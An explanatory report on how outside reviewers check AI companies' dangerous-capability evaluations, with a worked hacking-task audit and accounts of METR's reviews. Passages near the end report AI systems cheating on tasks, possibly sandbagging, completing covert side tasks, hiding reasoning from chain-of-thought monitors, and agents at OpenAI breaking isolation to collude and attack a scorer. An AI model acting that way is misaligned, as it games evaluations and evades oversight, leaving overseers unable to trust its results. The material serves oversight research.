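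| Submission | Tasks, harness, grader, analysis scripts, software versions, instructions and access to the tested checkpoint | cascad and the American Economic Association, except for the checkpoint |
| Review before the run | The board approves the tasks, marking rules and analysis plan | IRBs approve study plans; the Zurich unit reviews code before researchers open test data |
| Review after the run | The board reruns a sample of attempts, reads transcripts it selects and recalculates the score | cascad reruns code and compares results; reading transcripts has no precedent among these bodies |
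| Verdict | Accept, accept with stated limits, return for correction or reject | IRBs and data editors, except for the stated limits |
| Deadline | Ten working days before the run and five after it | Untried |
| Appeal | New reviewers repeat the disputed check | Nüst and Eglen suggest a second opinion when publication depends on a check; a formal appeal is untried |
| Public record | A certificate for every verdict, including rejections | CODECHECK publishes certificates; doing so for secret code on dangerous skills is untried |

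The trigger covers claims that a model is safe enough, since a mistake in those claims could do the most harm. If a company announced that its model had crossed a threshold and that it had added the safeguards it promised, the board would review the tests of those safeguards but would not need to confirm the score. A company that ran no suitable evaluation would have nothing to submit, so it could not claim that its model was below the threshold.

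The deadlines are a guess based on some evidence. A CODECHECK takes a few hours. In a large project whose teams reproduced published studies and often tested how robust the results were, about half the teams worked on their report for 5 to 20 days. About 8% took more than 100 days, typically because they had found major errors and had to discuss them with the original authors. Five days after the run would therefore be enough only if the board already knew the code from the earlier review. The countdown should also pause when the board finds a serious fault. If the board ran late for any other reason, the public record would list the evaluation as unreviewed, because automatic approval would reward a company for submitting many confusing files. Whether the release would have to wait depends on the board's legal power.

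Before the run, the board would also have to decide how closely its score must match the company's. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues describe a rule that measures the difference as a percentage of the original:

percentage error = (new result − original result) ÷ original result × 100

Under this rule, an error below 10% is minor. That might be fine for an ecology paper, but it is too loose for Anthropic's estimate of 1.88. If a reviewer reran the analysis and got 2.02, the error would be about 7%, but the new figure would be above the threshold of 2. The board should therefore ask whether the difference could change the conclusion. If it could, the board might accept the score only if it is reported with the caveat that it does not show which side of the threshold the model is on.

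In an appeal, the new reviewers would see the first reviewers' notes and the company's reply, and would rerun the disputed part. They could overturn a finding that was factually wrong, such as a false claim that the grader had rejected a correct answer.

The certificate would state which version the board reviewed, what the board ran, which faults it found and how much each one changed the score. For secret code, the board could publish a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. An investigator with access to the code could later confirm that it was the version the board had approved. The certificate would also name the reviewers and list anything the company had refused to show them, so outside experts could criticise a weak review sooner than they could at Duke.

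## How an outside reviewer can check code and results

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes at least 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its new model attempts each task once, and the company reports 88 passes, or 44%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The rest of this section follows an outside reviewer who checks whether the 44% is right.

The reviewer has six checks to choose from. They appear here roughly in order of how much they demand from the company.

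| Check | What a good result shows | What the reviewer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | The code matches the company's description, as far as the reader can tell | Tasks, harness, grader and analysis scripts | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
| Recompute the score from stored transcripts | The reported figure follows from the recorded marks | Every transcript and mark, including those of crashed runs | Wrong marks, and attempts missing from the record |
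| Regrade a sample | Most of the marks are right | Transcripts, the marking guide and an expert in the task | Rare errors, and a set-up that kept the model from succeeding |
| Rerun the evaluation on the same checkpoint | The company's code gives about the same score again | The checkpoint, the original settings and computing time | Any mistake that the code repeats |
| Replicate it with the reviewer's own harness | The score doesn't depend on the company's harness | The checkpoint and weeks of engineering | Weaknesses that both harnesses share |
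| Test the elicitation | Extra effort doesn't raise the score much | A version of the model that refuses less, and sometimes permission to train it | Methods that nobody tried |

### Reading the code

The reviewer compares the time limit, tools, network access and error handling in the code with the company's written method. The reviewer can also test the grader on a complete solution, a half-finished one and an empty file.

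In the example, the reader finds a line that marks an attempt as failed if it ends without a final answer. That is fair when the model gives up, but the line also applies when the test computer crashes halfway through. The reader can't tell from the code alone how often that happened.

The share of defects that people find by reading ordinary software varies widely across studies. In Michael Fagan's first study of formal inspections, from 1976, inspectors found 82% of the known defects, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). Later results were mostly lower. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reports a median of 30% and a mean of 34%, with a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), readers found about 43% of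 the defects without a checklist and 35% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same paper cites an average of 57% from earlier work.

If a company says an outsider has read its evaluation code, it has probably removed between a third and a half of the faults. The true share may be lower, because researchers can count only the faults that they planted or that someone found later.

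How many faults a reader catches also depends on the type of fault. In the one study Wagner could find on this, readers caught about 71% of computation errors but only 21% of data-handling errors. Testing the software did little better on data-handling errors, catching about 25%. This is a problem for evaluation code, which mostly handles data, matching attempts to tasks and marks to attempts.

A second reviewer can find faults that the first missed. If two reviewers each find 30% of the faults independently, they find 51% between them. In practice, they tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the combined figure is lower. Choosing good reviewers probably helps more than refining the procedure. One group of researchers found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many faults they found, and that changes to the process made almost no difference.

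Reading code is also slow. The median in Wagner's survey was about 11 staff-hours per thousand lines, so a 5,000-line harness would take roughly 56 staff-hours.

AI models can read far more code than people can, but they notice different things. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) tested how well ten leading models could find bugs in 20 open-source projects, using the code as it stood at the start of 2025. It checked their findings against 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When a model audited a whole project at once, it found less than 1% of these bugs. When the researchers split each project into small groups of files, the best configuration found 20.8%, at a cost of $1,185 for all 20 projects.

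Most of the models' other findings were real bugs too. A panel of AI judges accepted about 85% of the findings it examined, and a person who graded 180 of them without seeing the panel's verdicts mostly agreed. The models reported many local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some type of input. A reviewer should therefore use a model in addition to a human reader, not as a replacement.

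Models seem to do better on a narrower job. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that cross-checks a benchmark's task descriptions, reference solutions and graders. On 50 biology tasks, it found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified, for less than $15. The models had a limited set of files and were asked specifically whether the grader would score a valid solution fairly. The low price makes the system worth trying on a company's private harness, though the result doesn't show how well the models would do there.

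### Recomputing the score

Next, the reviewer takes the transcripts and marks from the system where the harness stored them and adds up the score with a separate script. In the example, 20 of the 200 transcripts ended because the test computer crashed, and the company counted these as failures. Without them, the model passed 88 of 180 tasks, or 48.9%.

The reviewer has to read those 20 transcripts before discarding them. If the model carelessly crashed the machine, it may be right to count the task as a failure. If long tasks crash more often than short ones, leaving them out removes some of the hardest tasks and makes the model look stronger. The best solution is to run the 20 tasks again. The model's score would still be 44% if it failed them all and would be 54% if it passed them all, and the threshold lies between those two scores.

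The reviewer should also look for missing test runs. A company that ran the whole test three times and kept only the lowest score would still have all 200 transcripts for that run, and the sums would be correct. Records of computing time, or a log that numbers each run as it starts, would reveal the other two runs.

Transcripts can also show that a score measures something other than ability. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute audited 6,390 transcripts. One model had refused about 30% of the tasks by entering a refusal in the tool meant for submitting answers. A script that only counts passes would treat each refusal as a failed attempt. The low score would be calculated correctly, but it would be poor evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

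The same paper reports two tests of whether transcripts help an automated auditor. In a project that audited 168 benchmarks, the auditor found more major problems when it had transcripts for some of them. BenchGuard's detection rate on one scientific benchmark rose from 83.3% to 91.7% when a single model received full transcripts. On a second benchmark, where only summaries were available, the improvement was inconsistent. Reviewers should therefore ask for full transcripts, not a company's summary of them.

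Anyone who reads a failed attempt has to decide whether the model or the test was at fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its AI auditor not to report a problem if the task was fair and the model wrote bad code. Without such a rule, a reviewer who wanted to show that a model was dangerous could blame the test for every failure.

### Regrading a sample

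So far the reviewer has accepted the grader's marks. To check them, the reviewer randomly picks 40 of the 92 attempts marked as failed and gives them to a security expert, who marks them without seeing the original marks. The expert finds that 4 of the 40 succeeded. Perhaps the model got into the target computer by a route the grader did not recognise.

If 10% of all 92 failures were wrong, the model would have about 9 more passes and a score of 54%. A reviewer who stopped here would report that the model had crossed the threshold. But regrading only failures can only raise a score. The reviewer also needs to regrade some passes, and when the expert marks 40 of the 88, 2 turn out to be failures. The estimate is now:

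(88 × 38/40 + 92 × 4/40) ÷ 180 = 92.8 ÷ 180 = 51.6%

| Step | Passes | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's report | 88 | 200 | 44.0% |
| Leave out 20 crashed runs | 88 | 180 | 48.9% |
| Allow for successes marked as failures | about 97 | 180 | 54.0% |
| Allow for failures marked as successes | about 93 | 180 | 51.6% |

The estimate is above the threshold, but it depends on only six errors in two small samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 56%. If the reviewer corrects only those six errors, the model has 90 passes in 180 attempts, which is exactly 50%. One more error could then determine whether the model is above the threshold, so the expert has to mark the remaining 100 attempts.

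Sampling would have been enough if the model had been far from the threshold. With 60 passes in 180 attempts and the same error rates, the estimate would be about 38%, and the upper end of the interval would be well below 50%.

The expert's marks can be wrong too, especially if the marking guide is vague. A second expert could mark some of the same attempts, and the two could discuss any disagreements. For programming tasks, the reviewer can ask for stronger evidence than an opinion. *TestJack* (2026) uses an AI agent to examine attempts that passed a benchmark's official tests. The agent looks for parts of the model's code that the tests never run, and for code written to satisfy the tests without solving the problem. It must then write a new test that demonstrates the fault, and a second agent checks whether that test is fair given the original instructions. For hacking tasks, the reviewer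 could similarly ask the expert to repeat the break-in before changing a failure to a success.

### How many transcripts to read

A sample of 40 is good for estimating a common error but poor for finding a rare one. If a fault is present in a share p of the attempts, and the reviewer reads n of them at random, then:

chance of missing the fault completely = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 2% of attempts, a reviewer who reads 40 transcripts has a 45% chance of seeing no example of it. The reviewer has to read 149 to bring that chance below 5%. To meet the same 5% threshold, the reviewer needs 29 transcripts for a fault in 10% of attempts and 299 for a fault in 1%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about 3 divided by the fraction of attempts that have the fault.

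These figures assume that the total number of attempts is much larger than the number the reviewer reads. When the total is small, the reviewer can read fewer. If 4 of the 180 attempts in the example had the fault, reading 95 would be enough. The figures also assume that the reviewer always recognises the fault. A reviewer who notices it only half the time would need to read 299 transcripts to find a 2% fault. The formula does not work if the company picks the transcripts.

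Reading transcripts at random is an impractical way to find very rare events. If each of the three break-ins among Anthropic's 141,006 evaluation runs took up a single run, a reviewer would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. Searching for connections to outside addresses would be much more practical. But a search only finds what the reviewer thought to look for, so a random sample is still useful for finding unexpected faults.

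### Rerunning the evaluation

Even 180 perfect marks show only what the model did on one occasion. The reviewer can run the company's code again on the same checkpoint, but the second score will probably differ a little from the first.

Part of the variation comes from the random choices a model makes when it writes. Switching those off doesn't remove all of the variation. A computer rounds its results, so the order in which it adds numbers can slightly change the total, and that order may depend on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different outputs. In a hacking task, one different word near the start could lead the model to try a different attack.

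If the model had a 50% chance of solving each of the 180 tasks, two properly conducted runs could differ by 10 percentage points by chance. Real runs usually differ less, because the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. Still, a rerun that gave 47% would not show that a score of 51.6% was wrong. Running each task ten times would narrow the uncertainty to about 2 points either way, but would take ten times as much computing.

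The company should decide in advance what counts as crossing the threshold. It could use the average over many runs, or the upper end of the confidence interval if it wants to be cautious. If it waits until it has the scores, it can choose whichever rule lets it release the model.

Since full reruns are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The 44% result meets at least two of these criteria. A rerun on computers more reliable than the company's might also have revealed the crashes, but not the wrong marks.

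### Using another harness and trying harder

A reviewer can build a new harness to find out whether the score depends on the company's harness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If the two scores differ, the reviewer can narrow down the cause by running both the company's grader and the new one on both sets of transcripts. If the graders agree about every attempt, the difference must come from the harnesses or from chance.

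Both harnesses may still get less out of the model than a determined hacker would. To check, the reviewer can give the model more time, better tools, advice from a security expert, or further training on similar tasks, and see how its score changes. If the score rises from 52% to 70% when the model gets twice as long, the original time limit was too short to show what it could do. If the score barely changes after several such tests, the company's figure is more credible.

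The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The 66% figure is more relevant to a hacker who can try again without being caught, but a single attempt may be the fairer test if a failed attack raises an alarm.

Refusals need separate treatment, because a model may be able to do a task it refuses. The Frontier Model Forum says a version of the model with limited safety training may be helpful, as long as the assessor can keep it secure. A harder problem is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A reviewer who sees only the model's answers may not be able to tell this from a lack of ability.

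Testing cannot prove that a model is unable to do something, because someone may find a better prompt after the release. A reviewer can only report which methods they tried, how much effort they put in and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

### Tying the result to the released model

All this work is wasted if the company tests one model and releases another. This can happen unintentionally, since companies often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run.

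Hashes are the safeguard that takes the least effort. Before the test, the company computes hashes of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the tasks, the harness and the grader, and records them in a log that it cannot edit later. At release, a reviewer with access to the servers computes the hash of the weights in use and compares it with the one in the log. If the company has compressed the model, the hashes won't match, and the company will have to show how it made the new file or test the compressed version.

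A hash identifies a file but doesn't prove that the file produced a particular transcript. Karvonen and colleagues have a method for checking this. To write each token (a word or piece of a word), a model gives every possible token a score, ℓ. The software then adds some random noise, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

total for a token = ℓ + T × g

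The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed. A reviewer who has the same weights, settings and seed can recalculate the totals and see which token the model should have picked. If the transcript contains a different token, the reviewer measures how far its total falls below the highest one. Rounding normally causes small gaps, but the average gap is larger if the company used a different model or different settings.

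In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the company was honest. After 300 tokens, the method could detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature when the company and the reviewer used different chips. Checking is several times faster than generating the text, because the reviewer's computer can process the whole transcript at once. However, the harness has to record the seeds, and the reviewer needs the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The reviewer could run the check on the company's premises, but would then have to trust the company's computers.

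Secure hardware would allow a check without handing over the weights. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot look into, and then sign a statement of what they ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for evaluations:

1. The reviewer and the company each confirm that the sealed area is running the agreed software.
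2. The company loads the encrypted model, and the reviewer loads the encrypted tasks and evaluation code.
3. The chip runs the evaluation and produces a score.
4. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the tasks, and the statement goes into a public log.

This technique produces a score without showing the reviewer the weights or the company the test questions. It can also confirm later that the model the public is using is the one that received that score.

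The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip (GPU), the type that normally runs AI models. A similar processor without the protection cost $2.61. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares this unprotected processor with the GPU.) The researchers also had to compress the model, which then scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. In a test for dangerous skills, a drop like that could make a model that is above a threshold appear to be below it.

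Newer chips have considerably reduced the slowdown from this protection. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with the protection built in. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) is less favourable, with responses taking about 21–30% longer. On the more recent B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. The B200 figures come from Confidential.ai, a vendor that stands to benefit from low numbers. Even a 40% loss would be tolerable for an evaluation that takes a few days. The greater concern is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips.

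A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. The company's computer generates a proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, and anyone can check the proof without learning the model's weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes such a system for outside auditors but reports measurements only on very small models.

For larger models, the proofs take far too long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, takes 388 seconds to prove one calculation by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, though checking the proof takes only 2.4 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite a different system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for the same model. They also cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a slightly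 larger model, plus 23 days of preparation. One attempt at a hacking task may be many times longer than 2,000 tokens.

Lighter methods are fast enough to use but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the company's computer commit to a record of its calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveal small parts of it on request. This method relies on the observation that different models leave distinguishable traces in those parts, which is not mathematically certain. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report that their scheme adds less than 1% to the running time of LLaMA2, and the checker does not need a powerful GPU. Reviewers could use methods like these for spot checks now and leave zero-knowledge proofs for the future.

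None of these methods can show that a test measures the right thing. In the example, a secure chip would have signed the score of 44% even though it included the crashes and wrong marks. The signature would also be valid if the hacking tasks were much easier or harder than real attacks. The design by Schnabl and colleagues could even hinder a reviewer, because only one overall score leaves the sealed area. To regrade attempts, the reviewer would need a version that also releases the transcripts.

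### What an assessment is for, and how much it can rule out

Companies describe many kinds of outside work as third-party testing. The Frontier Model Forum separates them by function:

- **Confirmation** checks the company's own evaluation, by rerunning it or by reviewing its method and argument.
- **Robustness** work tests the company's safety claims by other means. The assessor may use their own tasks and harness, or try to get around the model's safeguards as an attacker would.
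- **Supplementation** gives the company skills or staff that it lacks, for instance when a biologist designs a test for it.

The first four checks in the ladder are for confirmation, while the reviewer's own harness and the elicitation test are for robustness. Supplementation may greatly improve an evaluation, but it is not a review, because the biologist has helped produce the result and someone else should check it. If the only information in a system card is that outside experts were involved, readers can't tell whether those experts confirmed the results, tested their robustness, or supplemented the evaluation.

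The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a threshold, and that a model near one might benefit from robustness work too. This is a sensible way to save money, but it relies on the company's own score to judge how far away the model is. If poor elicitation produced a score of 20%, the model would seem safely below the threshold, and nobody would do the robustness work that could reveal the mistake. Reviewers should at least test the elicitation briefly before they accept that a model is far below the threshold.

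*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a company's safety and security as a whole, so evaluation results are only part of what an auditor examines.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an online interface, and a few private documents | Dangerous skills that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in the documents | Skills that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal; any deliberate concealment |
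| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff in several teams | Careless testing; a selection of only the favourable results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with authority to look into any concern | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Tampering with the auditor's monitoring; collusion between several parties |
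| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper's writers acknowledge that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they might benefit if audits became standard, but the table openly lists what the cheaper audits cannot find.

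Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor's correct conclusions about one model may not hold for the whole company. The company may have a riskier model in internal use that it did not show the auditor. It may also give the audited model a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit without changing the weights. The hash would still match, so at AAL-2 and above the auditor keeps monitoring what the company has deployed.

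A higher level does not automatically include every check on the ladder. In the hacking example, an AAL-1 auditor would run private tests and might get a score above 50%, but would not have the company's transcripts to explain the difference. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and would have a good chance of noticing the crashed runs. But the paper's list of methods for AAL-2 does not mention regrading, and the auditor should add it because a reproduction would repeat the wrong marks. Regrading the 100 attempts that the expert has not yet marked would take 50 hours, at half an hour each, which is a small part of a $1 million audit.

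## What outside reviewers of AI companies have seen, done and found

The reviewer in the hacking example could read the harness and open every transcript, but real outside reviewers have mostly worked from documents, written answers and conversations with company staff. METR carried out or took part in nearly all the reviews below. It often ran its own tests on the companies' models, but the materials it lists do not include a company's harness, grader or analysis scripts. It has therefore been good at finding weak arguments, but has largely depended on the companies to admit faulty measurements.

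### A checklist and one interview

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low and gave METR a draft to review.

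METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private material METR received, including the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and samples of data from alignment tests, which look for aims that the developers did not intend. METR also saw the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds, and could ask Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, about its work on an early checkpoint. The list does not include the code that produced the test data. METR had already measured the models' time horizons on its own tasks.

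A small METR team worked on the review from 20 August to 28 October. To cover what it could not inspect, the team asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, as METR had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. The assumptions included that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in an evaluation at any point in training, and that METR knew about every tool and setting that gave the model extra abilities. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

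METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the checklist. Such interviews are a sensible way to test a company's honesty, but a single one is a weak test.

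The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. Before answering, a model writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, which staff can read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes certain thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. METR got an important fact corrected without access to any code, but only because Anthropic's staff looked again and reported what they found.

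Anthropic argued partly from the similarity between Opus 4 and earlier models, using estimates of how much computation had gone into each. METR received some of the method behind these estimates but could not verify them. METR also briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on a METR dataset, but dropped the idea after Anthropic's researchers helped it conclude that the dataset covered the wrong kinds of behaviour.

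METR sorts its objections by severity. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, while a critical issue probably does affect that conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version had 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions, though some of the final issues were new. METR was still concerned that a model might learn to recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, which would make good behaviour in alignment tests less reassuring.

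METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic's team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and chose to publish before both sides had settled their disagreements.

### A flaw that Anthropic disclosed in private

METR's next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026 and sent criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic delivered a revised report on 3 March, and METR submitted an updated review the next day. The material METR received included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of another internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

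One of those answers concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models and called the finding concerning. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower.

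METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer with the code could have looked for those mistakes, but METR could only adjust its confidence. The methodological problems may have made the published score too high, but it may also have been too low, because METR thought extra training might raise it. METR does not describe the problems, so other researchers can't check whether their own tests share them.

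In another case, METR came a little closer to reviewing code. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards during training, for any that might encourage power-seeking. METR read the prompt for this scan, which is part of the scan's code, and recommended changing it to ask more explicitly what the scoring rewarded. Reviewers can improve a measurement by reading its prompt in this way. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, but Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which removed most of METR's concern.

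METR's own tests added evidence that the documents could not provide. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its attempts. This was one of several kinds of misbehaviour that made METR doubt whether Anthropic's alignment tests would catch everything.

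METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. But it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A review done before the release would not have had that evidence.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) recommends the review of the February draft because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Other reviewers should also publish both reviews, because readers who saw only the later one would not know how many problems the company had missed on its own.

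METR also assessed Anthropic's five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought all five were justified on balance, though it would have worded one label differently and thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm. In 2025, METR had confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in its public report, and had persuaded Anthropic to publish more about how the models differed. A reviewer who can see both versions can at least tell the public whether the hidden text would change the conclusion.

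Anthropic also had some control over METR's text. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it checked the March review for sensitive information, and METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR was free to tell people that a review was under way.

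### One missing answer in a survey of 16

In May 2026, METR published its criticism of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The section relied on a staff survey because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations that they no longer gave a useful upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

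The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. The survey's opening line told employees that their answers would be one of the main inputs to Anthropic's decision about a threshold, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) warns that such wording could nudge people towards answers that make the model look weaker.

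Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages, then reported that no participant believed the model had met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 participants thought it unlikely that the model had met the threshold and one had not directly answered. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

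Counting a missing answer as a "no" is much like counting a crashed attempt as a failure. The reviewer found this mistake by asking what had happened to each answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not fully judge whether the messages had pressured the five employees, though it had no particular reason to think they had.

METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. A model that cannot completely replace researchers could still speed up AI progress enormously by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%", along with other measures of progress.

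The review began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. Anthropic had supplied the survey questions, another internal review and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. METR does not mention the code for Anthropic's internal tests of AI research in its account. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied considerably on its own evaluations and on the fact that the model had already been in public use for months. With only the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

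METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where it lacks expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of the risk report that preceded the August 2026 one, and in October it was reviewing the August report's chapter on these weapons, according to a Reuters story on NDTV. The story does not report SecureBio's findings or whether it examined any code.

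Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, also has the authority to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when the report came out, as thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR also tried a review that did not start from a company's own argument. In February and March 2026, it examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about the models' abilities, how they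 were used and monitored internally, and the pace of progress.

METR ran its own evaluations on these models, testing robustness in the Frontier Model Forum's sense rather than checking the companies' scores. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to become easier for agents over the following months.

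None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the veto that Anthropic held over METR's other reviews that spring, but each could remove or anonymise its own private information. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that it did not often push back on redactions.

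A company could also have left the project at any point before it approved the use of its private information, without anyone outside knowing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR avoided comparing the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. It says that it stands by its conclusions, but that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

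METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it needs the companies' cooperation. Partly for that reason, companies could withdraw without public disclosure, which made joining less risky for them. That may have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt. In a regular review, companies should not be able to hide a withdrawal, because those with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw quietly.

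### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine its internal records. They initially had two days on site. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out important details.

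METR published the findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

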